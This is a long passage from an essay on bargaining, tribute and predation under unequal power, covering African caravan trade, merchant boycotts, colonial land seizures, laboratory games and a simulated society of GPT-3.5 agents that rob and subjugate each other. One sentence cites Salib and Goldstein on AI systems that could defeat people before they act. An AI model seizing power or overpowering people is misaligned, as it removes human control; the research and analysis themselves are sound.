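A caravan with a discount factor of 0.95 values trade at 13.3 and plunder at 12, so it will pay up to 1.3 in tribute. If one visitor in ten is a raider and the village loses 9 in each raid, the other nine visitors have to pay 1 each to cover the loss. If two in ten are raiders, the other eight would have to pay 2.25 each. That is above their limit of 1.3, so the village recovers only part of its losses.

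The villages usually asked for things that would not attract the next raider, such as an ox to slaughter at once, alcohol, or a novelty like a watch. Chiefs could insist on payment by, for example, refusing to provide guides or keeping the only canoe on their own side of the river.

### How good the African evidence is

Leeson's main evidence is the timing of credit's spread. Villagers could keep rubber from raiders by leaving it in the forest, but they had no such way to protect people, so credit should have spread as the trade moved away from slaves. Angola abolished slave trading in 1836 and slavery in 1858, and ivory, rubber and wax grew in importance from the 1840s onwards. The sources rarely mention credit to villagers in the first half of the nineteenth century but often do in the second.

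This fits the theory, but Leeson's travellers visited in the second half of the century, so earlier evidence may be missing partly for lack of witnesses. Credit was also common in the slave trade. Menz (2023) finds that international credit networks financed the growth of slaving around the Angolan port of Benguela in the eighteenth century. Pesquisa FAPESP reports the historian Joseph Miller's view that Lisbon merchants, who controlled this finance, supplied most of the goods that traders used to buy slaves in the interior. Those loans may have reached only the traders, so they do not refute Leeson's claim about villages.

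Pogge had a simpler explanation for the credit. He thought villagers were little inclined to gather anything unless someone paid them first. The villagers may have had both reasons, and we cannot tell from outsiders' reports which mattered more.

A more serious problem is that some of these communities were not weak. *Reassessing the Significance of Firearms in Central Africa* (Macola 2010) notes that the Luvale people of the upper Zambezi had no guns in the 1790s but many by the early 1850s. They sold slaves to the caravans and sometimes attacked them. Leeson's examples of tribute include a tax that the Luvale chief Kakenge took from visiting traders. The missionary François Coillard described this tax, and his account of the same visit, in 1895, also describes war dances, young men with guns and a meeting place full of weapons. Kakenge's tax looks more like a toll he could collect by force.

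Leeson accepts that some chiefs had this power, but thinks most did not. His evidence supports the claim that credit and tribute were common in trade with armed caravans, but it is less clear how often they prevented a robbery.

### Merchants who could stay away

Medieval merchants also faced much stronger hosts, but they could take their business elsewhere. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue that merchant guilds used this mobility to protect merchants. A later book chapter on the same theory, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, gives an early example of a collective boycott. Around 1050, the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged a group of Jewish traders a 10% tariff instead of the usual 5%. They sent their goods to Tunisia, and after a year he dropped the increase.

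A merchant acting alone has much less influence. Suppose a ruler collects an average of 3 a year in taxes from each of 100 merchants, has a discount factor of 0.9, and could confiscate goods worth 20 from any of them. Each merchant's future taxes are worth 27 to the ruler. If everyone stays away after one robbery, the ruler gains 20 and loses 2,700. If only the victim stays away, the others may take over his business, in which case the ruler loses almost nothing. The chapter proves that this problem always arises when trade is at the level that maximizes total profit, because adding or removing one merchant at that level does not change the total.

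A boycott is also hard to maintain. Once most merchants have left, the few who remain are worth more to the ruler, who can tempt them with special terms. German merchants in Bruges ran into this problem after a boycott in 1280. The city respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but not those of the Germans, whose local office had no power over merchants back home.

German towns gradually made their boycotts hold by punishing towns that didn't comply. When they cut off food exports to Norway in 1284, they posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers, and they shut Bremen's merchants out of all their trading offices because Bremen refused to take part. In 1358 they boycotted Bruges and threatened to expel any town that broke the boycott. Bruges offered Cologne privileges, but Cologne turned them down, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

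Historians and economists disagree about how much guilds relied on such methods. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, show that a guild could sustain a boycott without punishing its members, as long as it could limit who joined.

Dessí and Ogilvie reject the whole account in *Social Capital and Collusion*. They point out that most merchant guilds operated only in their home towns. A major trading centre often had half a dozen foreign guilds, which fought each other in court and sometimes in the streets, so a joint boycott was unlikely. They think rulers welcomed guilds mainly because guilds paid them for monopolies. The Bruges episode shows that a boycott could work against a strong city, but not that guilds usually existed for protection.

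### Hiding wealth or destroying it

People who cannot leave may be able to make their wealth harder to find. Grain ripens all at once and is stored where a tax collector can see it, while many roots can stay in the ground until needed. Mayshar, Moav and colleagues (2019) find in *The Origin of the State* that growing cereals led to more hierarchical societies, but that having productive land did not. According to the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation* (2022), the researchers think root crops spared people an elite that would tax them, but also held back economic development by preventing states from forming.

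Hidden wealth is also hard to spend safely. Congolese miners could conceal their gold, but Sánchez de la Sierra found that armed groups taxed the villages where the miners spent it.

A more drastic method is for the weaker party to destroy some of its own wealth. Suppose a village owns goods worth 100, and its neighbours have an even chance of seizing them in a raid that would cost them 40. The raid is worth 50 − 40 = 10 to the neighbours, so they attack. If the village first destroys slightly more than 20, the raid is no longer worthwhile. The village keeps nearly 80, compared with the 50 it could expect to keep if the neighbours attacked.

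Leeson thinks this explains human sacrifice among the Kond people of eastern India in the early nineteenth century. Kond villages often raided each other. At least once a year, their tribes bought victims from outside at great expense and killed them at a public festival. *Economics of Human Sacrifice* (Conversable Economist, 2014) explains Leeson's idea that sacrifice was harder to fake than burning a few crops, because the sellers spread news of the price and the festival drew a crowd.

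British officials tried for years to end the practice by punishment and persuasion. The Konds gave it up when the British offered them security and a way to settle disputes. Conversable Economist considers this Leeson's strongest evidence, but suggests the killings may also have held the group together and made ferocity acceptable. The security offer would fit that explanation too, since people who no longer have to fight have less need to be ferocious.

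A weaker party can also threaten to destroy some of its wealth if it is attacked. In the first section's example, cheaper weapons raised the value of seizure to 115, compared with 100 for trade. If the victim would burn a fifth of what the attacker hopes to seize, S falls from 150 to 120 and seizure is worth only 88. An attacker who believes the threat does better by trading, so nothing is burned.

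A threat to burn the fields deters an attacker only if the attacker believes it. People who expect to lose everything may be willing to burn their fields, but if the attacker offers to leave them enough to live on, they have a reason not to. The offer can undermine the threat even if the attacker means to break its word.

If the two sides can make binding agreements, the weaker party might do better to pay the attacker to avoid a fight. *Efficient Plunder* calls such deals "plunder contracts". The weaker party is still robbed, but it loses less than it would in a fight.

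### Skills and allies

Some wealth exists only in a person's head. In 1853 a trader named Chapman visited the Kololo, who then ruled Barotseland, a kingdom on the upper Zambezi. The Kololo had a few guns but knew little about repairing them. Chapman repaired the five that were easiest to fix and received an elephant tusk worth £15. The Kololo could have taken his goods by force, but not his knowledge of guns.

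Such protection lasts only until others learn the skill. Macola reports that by the mid-1870s an official at the Barotseland court was repairing guns with excellent tools he had made himself. Skilled people are also vulnerable to capture if an owner can tell whether they are working properly.

A weak party can look for an ally. Jipumpu, a Kaonde leader in what is now Zambia, is said to have had a single muzzle-loader when he took power in about 1880. He allied himself for a time with raiders from the north and traded with the caravans, and by about 1897 he had enough guns to defeat a large expedition from Barotseland. The caves in his hilltop stronghold also helped, because most of his people could shelter there from gunfire. He also used his new strength to raid some of his less well armed neighbours for slaves.

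An ally can also make matters worse. When the Congolese army drove out rebels who had been taxing villages, the rebels came back to plunder the villages. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues report in *On the Ends of the State* that this did not happen where the government negotiated with rebels instead, although negotiating damaged the government's legitimacy.

### A stronger party with fewer weaknesses

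The caravans could not see what villagers had hidden, did not collect their own rubber and did not want to settle. Many of these methods would fail against a stronger party without such limits.

| Device | If the stronger party sees everything | If it can do the work itself | If it wants the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade on credit** | Works | Fails if its own work pays better | Fails |
| **Tribute** | Works | Fails when trade does | Fails |
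| **Boycott** | Works | Fails if it no longer needs the trade | Fails |
| **Hiding wealth** | Fails | Works | Fails |
| **Destroying wealth in advance** | Works better | Works | Fails unless the land itself is ruined |
| **Scarce skills** | Work until it learns them | Fail | May save the person but not the land |
| **Allies** | Work | Work | Work unless they want the land too |
| **Threat to destroy** | Fails if it can act first | Works | Works if the land is easy to ruin |

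Being watched does little harm to a village that trades on credit, because it has not yet produced the goods a raider would take. The Konds even wanted others to see what they destroyed. But an attacker that sees everything may be able to stop the weaker party from carrying out a threat. Salib and Goldstein describe this danger in the case of AI systems that could win before people had time to destroy their own resources.

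The caravan's ability to do the work itself has a larger effect on trade. Suppose a caravan could earn 12 by sending its own men into the forest. It would lend to the village only if its discount factor were above 0.86, instead of 0.71. If it could earn 15, it would never lend, however patient it was. It might still leave the village alone, because the village's bare stores would not be worth robbing, but the villagers would lose their gains from trade.

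A stronger party that wants land is harder to deter, because villagers cannot hide a valley or put off producing it. If the land is worth 30 to the caravan's leader, a village with bare stores becomes a prize of 36, which is more than the 14 that a loan returns. The villagers could threaten to ruin the soil, but carrying out the threat would destroy their own livelihood.

Keeping stores empty also does little to protect villagers from a ruler who stays, because a resident official can take a share of the rubber whenever they bring it in. If a ruler could collect 2 a year after the costs of government, that income would be worth 20 at a discount factor of 0.9, as much as plundering full stores.

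European powers took control of most of Africa towards the end of the nineteenth century. Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer find in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble* that the prices of African exports rose sharply between 1835 and 1885. Higher prices make trade more valuable, but they also make it more valuable to control the places the goods come from.

King Lewanika of Barotseland accepted rifles from British concession-seekers in 1889 and 1890. By the end of the 1890s, the British South Africa Company governed his country and much of the surrounding region. The company treated this territory as acquired by treaty with him, which one official later called "a fiction". It banned unlicensed gun imports in 1901, and by the early 1920s the colonial authorities had brought African gun ownership under control.

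## What happened when colonisers wanted trade and when they wanted land

Colonial history offers a rough test of the four views. Some colonisers wanted goods that local people had to hunt, gather or grow, and others wanted the land those people lived on. Colonies also differed in how hard it was to use force and how likely anyone was to enforce an agreement. North America is the best-studied case, because European traders there bought furs from Native hunters for more than two centuries while European farmers took over most of the land.

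### The choice between fighting and negotiating

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, modelled land disputes between settlers and Native Americans. Each side compares what it expects to gain, after costs, from fighting and from negotiating a division of the land. *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* applies the model to wars between tribes and adds the two sides' gains from negotiating rather than fighting. If the total is positive, a side that gains a lot can compensate one that would rather fight. If it is negative, they fight or one of them retreats.

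Suppose a tract of land is worth 100 to each side, and both expect the settlers to win a war 70% of the time. A war would cost the settlers 20 and the tribe 15, while talks would cost each side 5. The settlers expect 70 − 20 = 50 from war, so they will accept a treaty only if it gives them land worth at least 55. The tribe expects 30 − 15 = 15 from war, so it will give up land worth as much as 80. The table shows what happens when one or two of these assumptions change.

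| Situation | Least land the settlers accept | Most land the tribe gives up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both expect the settlers to win 70% of the time** | 55 | 80 | Treaty |
| **Both expect the settlers to win 90% of the time** | 75 | 100 | Treaty on worse terms for the tribe |
| **Settlers expect to win 80% of the time, tribe puts it at 50%** | 65 | 60 | War |
| **First case, but taxpayers elsewhere pay the settlers' war costs** | 75 | 80 | Treaty |
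| **Taxpayers pay, and talks cost each side 10** | 80 | 75 | War |

As in the earlier bargaining examples, greater strength changes the terms of a deal, and disagreement about who would win a fight can prevent one. Deals also depend on how hard it is to negotiate, which varied from place to place. Anderson and McChesney thought treaties were harder to negotiate with the mobile western nations, where few leaders could commit everyone.

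Who pays for a war matters because the people who want it may not be the ones who bear its costs. Suppose a war would cost 1,000 and win land worth 600. If 100 settlers had to pay for it themselves, each would lose 4, and they would stay at home. If a million taxpayers share the cost, each settler gains 6 and each taxpayer loses 0.001, which is hardly worth protesting. Thomas Jefferson warned in 1792 that a war fought to please a few intruders on Native land would cost other Americans a thousand times the land's value in taxes.

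### Treaties and battles

The Hoover Institution counts some 375 treaties between the United States and Native nations, beginning in 1778. In every decade from 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles, according to a newspaper summary of Anderson and McChesney's figures in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties. After the army's expansion in the Civil War, battles became much more frequent and treaties stopped. (ICLE's *Raid or Trade?*, another summary, puts the end of the mostly peaceful period at about 1830.)

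Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the growth of a standing army. Until the Mexican War of 1846–48, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. A permanent army moved the cost of fighting to the public, and its officers could win promotion by fighting. *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)* (Birzer, 2017) reports that Anderson, in a later book, estimated that the Mexican War led to almost 11 more battles a year and the Civil War to about 25 more.

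These estimates show when fighting increased but cannot isolate the army's effect, because demand for land rose at the same time. The United States gained a vast territory in the Mexican War, and in 1862 Congress offered free farms to settlers and promised railway companies land that Native nations had not yet given up. The army's size does not fit the explanation perfectly either, because it fell from about 57,000 soldiers in 1867 to roughly half that by 1876, although it remained larger than before the Civil War. The Hoover Institution describes 5,000 soldiers patrolling a million square miles, against opponents who were generally better at this kind of fighting. Force was still expensive, so the change in who paid for it is a more plausible cause than a fall in its total cost.

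Friedman (2014) notes that the army kept records of its fights but that many small clashes probably went unrecorded, so some of the apparent rise in battles may reflect better records. Congress stopped the government from making treaties in 1871 because the House of Representatives resented paying for agreements that only the Senate could approve. Presidents and Congress then took land by order or statute, often without a battle. Comparing treaties with battles therefore no longer measures how often the United States traded and how often it used force after 1871.

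### Treaties signed under threat

Even before 1871, not every treaty was a trade. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed away their nation's land in the south-east, although the Cherokee government rejected the treaty. The army expelled most of the nation in 1838. A count of treaties and battles would still include the 1835 agreement as a treaty like any other. Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, cite an estimate that the removal cost the federal government the equivalent of 3% of US GDP in 1830. Taxpayers across the country therefore paid for Georgia and its neighbours to get the land, years before the Mexican War.

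In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, the legal scholar Kades argues that American officials used whatever mixture of payment, trickery and threats would get the land most cheaply, and he calls the choice between raid and trade a "false dichotomy". Officials bribed chiefs and bought land from whichever group would sell. In 1803 the Kaskaskia, by then about 30 people, ceded southern Illinois. When the Miami asked in 1809 to be paid what Americans charged each other for land, Governor William Henry Harrison threatened to end the talks. One official admitted that the Seminoles accepted their 1823 treaty only because they believed the United States could force them to.

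Colonists usually lost more than they gained from outright war. In King Philip's War of 1675–76, Native forces damaged or destroyed more than half of the towns in Plymouth Colony, and one in twelve of its men died. Kades models the choice between fighting and compromising as a game in which peace is worth a total of 10 to the United States and a tribe. If both refuse to compromise, they fight, and the United States gets 2 while the tribe gets nothing. If only the United States refuses, it gets 9 and the tribe gets 1. If only the tribe refuses, it gets 7 and the United States gets 3. The United States therefore had little reason to fight but a strong reason to convince the tribe that it would.

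The US government could also keep prices low by preventing its own citizens from bidding. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the government could buy Native land. In 1851 the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1.41 million, or about 6 cents an acre, according to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*. At the time, the government sold public land to settlers for at least $1.25 an acre. Surveying and selling the land cost money, but hardly enough to explain a twentyfold difference. The government then failed to pay what it owed. After a crop failure, the Santee went to war in 1862, and the army hanged 38 of them.

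Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested how military strength affected treaty terms and concluded that the government used its strength to pay less for land. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo model this in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*. The settlers first choose a level of violence, which can include driving away game animals, and the Native group decides how strongly to resist. The settlers then make an offer. In equilibrium, they use violence before making the offer to lower the price, even when the land changes hands without a war.

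This criticism means that Anderson and McChesney's treaty count is a poor measure of trade. Predation here includes taking land by threat, so a treaty counts as trade only if the nation could have refused the offer and kept its land. As in the earlier land price example, a threat of seizure can push the price close to nothing without anyone fighting. The criticism does not refute Anderson and McChesney's explanation of when the two sides fought. Kades thinks they show convincingly that the United States took little land by direct force, and they accept that the price depended on what each side expected from a war.

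Signed agreements also gave little protection once the land became more valuable. In 1851, Native nations in California signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify them, partly because the land the nations were to keep contained gold, and the nations lost all of this land without compensation. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills to the Lakota. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. In 1980, more than a century later, the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Lakota compensation.

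### Furs and farmland

Fur traders needed people who knew where to find animals and how to catch them. Stealing a stack of pelts would not have given them the next winter's catch. Farmers needed cleared land, and clearing it drove away the game that Native hunters lived on. Kades suggests that this difference may explain why the French, who mainly traded furs, had more peaceful relations with Native Americans than the British, who mainly farmed.

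French traders were also too few to impose their will. The historian Richard White describes the Great Lakes region as a "middle ground", where Native nations and Europeans accommodated each other because neither side could get what it wanted by force. That arrangement collapsed as American power grew. Over the same period, the newcomers' main interest changed from furs to farmland, so the region's history fits both the view that cooperation depends mainly on the balance of force and the view that it depends mainly on what the stronger party wants.

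Candela and Geloso examine the Acadians, French settlers who farmed around the Bay of Fundy, in what is now eastern Canada, and lived beside the Mi'kmaq from the early seventeenth century. Historians have found almost no violence between the two groups, although the Acadians grew from about 500 people in 1671 to 16,000 in 1755, when the Mi'kmaq numbered only about 2,500.

The fur trade cannot fully explain the peace in Acadia. Acadia's trade was perhaps a twentieth the size of the trade in other regions, such as Quebec and New York, where settlers and Native nations fought repeatedly. Candela and Geloso emphasise that neither France nor Britain governed Acadia closely. Settlers who started a war would have had to fight it themselves. Both communities also made decisions by near-unanimous agreement, so a minority could not easily draw the rest into a war.

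The Acadians also farmed land that the Mi'kmaq used relatively little. They built earth walls about five feet high around salt marshes, with gates that let fresh water drain and kept the sea out. The Mi'kmaq kept the wooded uplands where they hunted, and traded meat and furs for farm produce. Candela and Geloso interpret the walls as a commitment to peace, since a community that had invested so much in them had a lot to lose from a war. But the peace might have held simply because the Acadians did not want Mi'kmaq land.

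The Acadians then lost their own land, which New England settlers had wanted for decades. In 1755 British forces began deporting about 7,000 Acadians, and some 3,500 others fled. The British government had not approved the plan but later paid for it. The settlers who replaced the Acadians had a government and an army behind them, and by the 1760s they were taking Mi'kmaq village sites for farms, shipyards and mills. By then they also greatly outnumbered the Mi'kmaq, so we cannot separate the effect of government support from that of numbers in this case.

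Trade could become a way to acquire land. In an 1803 letter to Harrison, Jefferson said he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run up debts at government trading posts, because people who could not pay became willing to give up land. Similarly, in Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, a group that depends more on the settlers' economy is more likely to accept an offer for its land. Hunters who needed powder, cloth and kettles gained from the fur trade, but that need also left them less free to refuse later demands for land.

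### Nutmeg from the Banda Islands

In the early seventeenth century, the world's nutmeg came from the tiny Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia. The islanders sold it to merchants from across Asia. The Dutch East India Company wanted to be the only buyer, and from 1602 it pressed local leaders to sign contracts promising it their whole crop. The islanders kept selling to other merchants, who often paid better and brought more of the food and cloth they needed. In 1609 the islanders killed a Dutch admiral and dozens of his men.

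The company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded the islands in 1621 with nearly 2,000 men. About 15,000 people had lived there, and perhaps 1,000 remained afterwards. The Dutch killed or enslaved many of the others, more died of hunger, and some escaped to neighbouring islands. The company divided the nutmeg groves into 68 plots and gave them to Dutch planters, who brought in enslaved workers from elsewhere.

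The value of the nutmeg crop did not protect the islanders, because most of that value was in an asset, the trees. The trees went on bearing fruit without the islanders, and other people could learn to tend them. The company kept some of the survivors for their skill, but it needed far fewer than 15,000 people.

The company also gained more from conquest than the value of the trees. If the islanders could choose their buyers, European rivals would get nutmeg too and the price in Europe would fall. By seizing the islands, Coen could control the supply. Peaceful trade had been profitable, but a monopoly was likely to be much more profitable. The contracts did little to restrain the company, and the islanders' breaches gave Coen a justification for the invasion.

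### Rubber from the Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession from 1885 to 1908. Demand for rubber rose quickly in the 1890s, when bicycles and then cars began to use air-filled tyres. The Congo's rubber came from wild vines scattered through the forest, and Europeans could not gather much of it without local labour.

The colonisers in the Congo did not have to pay a fair price for rubber, however. From 1891 Leopold's government claimed the land it considered vacant and everything that grew wild there, so villagers could no longer legally sell their rubber to the highest bidder. Officials and private companies set quotas instead. The Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company typically demanded three or four kilograms of dried rubber from each man every fortnight, which took up most of his working time. Soldiers and company guards took women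 hostage until the men delivered, and burned villages that refused. Some cut off the hands of people they had shot to prove they had not wasted ammunition.

Rubber exports grew from about 100 tonnes in 1890 to about 6,000 in 1901. The company spent around 1.35 francs to collect a kilogram of rubber and ship it to Antwerp, where it could sell for up to 10. Edmund Morel, a shipping clerk who later led the campaign against Leopold's rule, saw from trade records that ships came back full of rubber and ivory but went out carrying mainly soldiers, guns and ammunition, and little that could have paid for the cargo.

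The armed caravans of west central Africa had also wanted wild rubber, and villagers could protect it by leaving it in the forest until they were paid. This did not work in the Congo, because Leopold's men could stay in or near a village and hold its people hostage. Rubber was also easy to weigh, so a guard could tell whether a man had met his quota without following him through the forest.

King Leopold II needed Congolese villagers' work, but he had no reason to let them refuse it. Fur suppliers could also be forced to work. In the eighteenth century, Russian traders in the Aleutian Islands held women and children hostage to make the men hunt sea otters. French traders on the Great Lakes were much less able to do this, because the hunters were armed, could move away, and could often sell to the British instead.

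Leopold's methods also destroyed much of the rubber supply. Collectors under pressure to meet quotas often cut the vines down instead of tapping them, and by about 1905 rubber was running out in some districts. Leopold had reason to hurry, because new plantations in Asia would eventually bring the price down. A ruler who expected the boom to last would have had more reason to preserve the vines, and perhaps also the people who tapped them.

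At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, the colonial powers promised to protect free trade and the welfare of the local population in the Congo basin, but for nearly two decades no government did much to enforce this. Morel's campaign and a British consul's 1904 report made Leopold's rule a diplomatic embarrassment, and Belgium took over the territory in 1908.

### Which explanation fits best

| Case | Main thing wanted | Could the colonisers get it without local people? | Result |
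|---|---|---|---|
| **French fur trade** | Furs | No | Mostly trade, with some wars |
| **Acadia before 1755** | Marshland, furs | Yes for marshland, no for furs | Peace |
| **US expansion** | Farmland, minerals | Yes | Dispossession, mostly by treaty |
| **Banda Islands** | Nutmeg monopoly | Yes, with enslaved workers | Conquest and mass death |
| **Congo Free State** | Rubber | No | Forced labour |

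The colonisers' aims seem to predict fairly well whether they would remove the local people or keep them in place, but are a much weaker guide to whether those who stayed would be free. How difficult or expensive it was to use force helps explain the latter, because fur traders who could not control the hunters had to pay them. It also helps explain why the United States preferred threats to battles for so long. Agreements are the weakest predictor in these cases, but no independent party was willing to enforce them, so the cases provide little evidence of how well an enforced agreement would have worked.

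Disease makes it harder to compare colonisers who wanted trade with those who wanted land. Estimates of the population of North America before Europeans arrived range from about one million to 18 million, and according to Kades the first epidemics often killed 80% or 90% of a community. He cites an estimate of only about 5,200 Native deaths from direct violence. That is surely too low, since later research puts the number of killings in California alone at more than 9,000 between 1846 and 1873. Even so, disease killed far more people than war did, and it weakened Native nations whether the newcomers wanted trade or land. Farming settlements also brought more people, and so more infection, than trading posts did. Some of the apparent difference between farmers and fur traders may therefore come from exposure to disease.

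Population growth also makes it hard to tell whether land changed hands because settlers wanted more of it or because they had grown stronger. The non-Native population of the United States rose from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. More settlers meant more demand for land, but also more votes for politicians who would send the army and a lower chance of Native victory. Between 1790 and 1871, land was more likely to change hands once settlers had moved into a neighbouring county, even in small numbers, which could reflect greater demand, greater strength or both.

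Anderson and McChesney's model leaves out racial ideology, which many colonisers used to justify what they did. Congress once described payment for Native land as a humane and expedient substitute for the sword, which it thought the "natural superiority" of civilised communities entitled them to use. Such beliefs probably made officials readier to break promises and less troubled by the deaths that followed. But people could seize land without such beliefs. British forces deported Acadians, who were white Europeans, and *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* describes a massacre in what is now South Dakota in about 1325, long before Europeans arrived. Archaeologists found the remains of at least 486 people from a farming village, apparently killed by rivals in a long struggle over good river land. Few of the dead were young women, probably because the attackers took them captive.

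The choice of cases may matter as much as any of these factors. The Banda Islands and the Congo are famous because so many people died there, and Acadia attracts attention because its peace was so unusual. Many places where traders and local people dealt with each other uneventfully have left fewer records. A fair test would start with a full list of encounters, including uneventful ones, and record what each side wanted before the outcome was known. The research on mass killings by Esteban and colleagues comes closer to this because it compares many countries and ethnic groups. But it covers only killings, so it would miss most of the forced labour in the Congo, as well as the treaties through which the United States acquired most of its land.

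## How people and language models behave when power is unequal

In colonial history, the demand for land and the power to take it usually grew together. Experimenters can separate the two by giving one player more power than the others, keeping everything else the same, and repeating the game with new players. But the stakes are small, and the rules determine in advance what players can do to each other.

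### Rich and poor sides in the laboratory

Durham and colleagues tested the paradox of power, in which a poorer side gains on a richer one by fighting harder. In 24 experiments, 279 subjects chose how much to produce and how much to fight, and the results supported the paradox. Hirshleifer and his co-authors think the paradox helps explain why politics often redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

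These results make it more plausible that people would behave like the parties with 80 and 20 units in the earlier example. But the contest was built into the design, so the results cannot show whether the two sides would have preferred to trade.

A gap in power can also widen during a game. In the *Ruling the Roost* experiment, groups of six competed repeatedly for prizes called chickens. When the rules allowed patronage (rewarding supporters), the top player won almost half of the chickens and the bottom player 2%, compared with 20% and 13% without patronage. Without patronage, winning a chicken also made a player less likely to win later ones. Patronage led to less inequality than the study's theory predicted.

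### Bosses and kings

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, gave groups of four people a shared fund of $120. Each person could take up to $30, in steps of $3, and the four then split the rest equally. A player who took $3 received only $1, and each person's share of the fund fell by 75 cents, so the taker gained 25 cents and the other three lost 75 cents each. The group earned $120 if nobody took anything and $40 if everyone took the maximum.

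In one version, three "peasants" chose first, then a "king" saw their choices and could take as much of the rest as he liked. In another, the last player was a "boss" who could take no more than $30. Across all versions, 280 subjects played in 70 groups, and each group played once, anonymously.

On average, each peasant took about $16.60, which left about $70 in the fund, and the king took $48 of that. Kings earned about $21.60 and peasants about $11. Together they earned about $55, not far above the minimum.

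The average king gained only $4 by taking $48 instead of nothing, and cost each peasant $12. A king who gave the peasants' losses an eighth of the weight of his own gains would have done better to take nothing. So most of these students, given power over strangers they would never meet, seem to have given the strangers' losses less weight than that. But some held back, since the kings together left nearly a third of what they could have taken.

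Peasants did not appear to protect themselves by taking less. Cox and colleagues found no significant link between how much the first three players left and how much the last one took, though with only 53 last movers, they could have missed a moderate link. Peasants also took more than people in groups of equals did, presumably because they expected the king to take what they left.

Ownership seems to have affected how much kings took. In a parallel game with the same possible payoffs, each player started with $10 of their own, every dollar they put into the group fund became $3, and the king could again take from the fund. Peasants left about as much in the fund as in the first game, $15.84 each compared with $13.41. But kings took only 63 cents on average, compared with $18.16 beyond the $30 that any player could take in the first game. The difference remained after Cox and colleagues ran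 more groups to check it.

They explain this by reciprocity. A peasant who pays into a fund has given something up, while one who leaves money in a common pool has only taken less than they might have. People may also hesitate to take what recently belonged to someone else. Either explanation somewhat supports the view that boundaries matter even when nobody enforces them, because the games differed only in who owned the money at the start.

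Weak players may also refuse to take part. Turchin, who writes about how societies evolve, describes an experiment in which a low-ranked player can reject a proposed division of a pot. If the player rejects it, a lottery weighted by rank decides who gets the whole pot. A player of rank 1 facing one of rank 9 would win one time in ten, and so should accept any offer above a tenth of the pot. Turchin writes that as the low-ranked player he would find the arrangement completely unfair and would not cooperate. That is only a guess about himself, but it fits the behaviour of African villagers who kept their stores empty when they expected robbery.

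### Exchange when theft costs nothing

In *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010) studied people who, unlike the kings and peasants, had something to trade. Subjects could specialise in producing different goods and exchange them, but anyone could also take anyone else's goods at no cost. In the first section's formula, p is 1 and C is 0, so only the prospect of future trade gives a player reason not to steal.

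Property emerged anyway in some cases but not others. It emerged where people formed groups, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded each other that everyone would benefit if nobody stole, and then acted accordingly. Kimbrough and his co-authors conclude that property is a convention, as Hume argued in 1740.

Conversation played a large part in this. Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a demonstration of the experiment in which students used a chat room to joke, coax and scold each other into playing fair. Wilson said they were laughing at how precarious respect for property was, because people were "boldly taking items from each other".

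In some versions, subjects could also pay for private protection, which made outcomes worse on average. One likely reason is that protection uses up resources, as arms do in the models of conflict. Protection may also signal distrust, but the average result does not show which reason mattered.

A follow-up, *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, compared people with simple software agents that returned good or bad treatment in kind and shifted towards whatever had earned them more. The agents had behaved like people when property was secure, but not when people could steal freely. In five of six sessions, people invented a custom of "mutual taking", in which each took what they wanted from the other, and exchange crowded out theft. When the experimenters gave the agents the option of mutual taking, the agents adopted it and again behaved like people.

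Experience with insecure property can also have lasting effects. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson placed subjects in three simulated villages, where they had to build a trading network to import a good available only abroad. Subjects with a history of unenforced property rights found it harder to develop the relationships they needed. This resembles Jha's finding that institutions from the medieval trade still reduced violence in Indian ports centuries later, though a laboratory history lasts hours at most.

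These experiments give some support to the view that gains from trade can restrain theft without a court. But everyone in them could steal, so a victim could steal back. A villager facing an armed caravan could not do that, and groups might find it much harder to agree on a custom if one member could take from the rest and lose nothing in return.

### Artificial Leviathan

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, built an early simulated society of nine agents, all run by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, an agent could farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or give something away. Agents could also submit to one another.

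The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. A victim who conceded permanently became the robber's subordinate and could never resist that robber again, but could expect protection against everyone else. If the robber later conceded to a third agent, the robber's subordinates also became that agent's subordinates.

If the victim resisted, each side's chance of winning depended on the difference in strength:

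chance of winning = 1/(1 + e^(rival's strength − own strength))

Hirshleifer's alternative to the share formula works in much the same way. Strength varied little between agents, with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so an agent two standard deviations stronger than average would beat an average one only about 60% of the time. Luck must therefore have strongly influenced who won.

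In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler, in one case after 21 days. The table gives averages from 85 runs, and Dai and colleagues changed the settings in many of them.

| Share of all actions | Before one agent ruled | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Robbery attempts** | 39% | 4% |
| **Robberies the victim resisted** | 31% | 1% |
| **Farming** | 48% | 74% |
| **Trade offers** | 13% | 23% |
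| **Accepted trades** | 4% | 7% |

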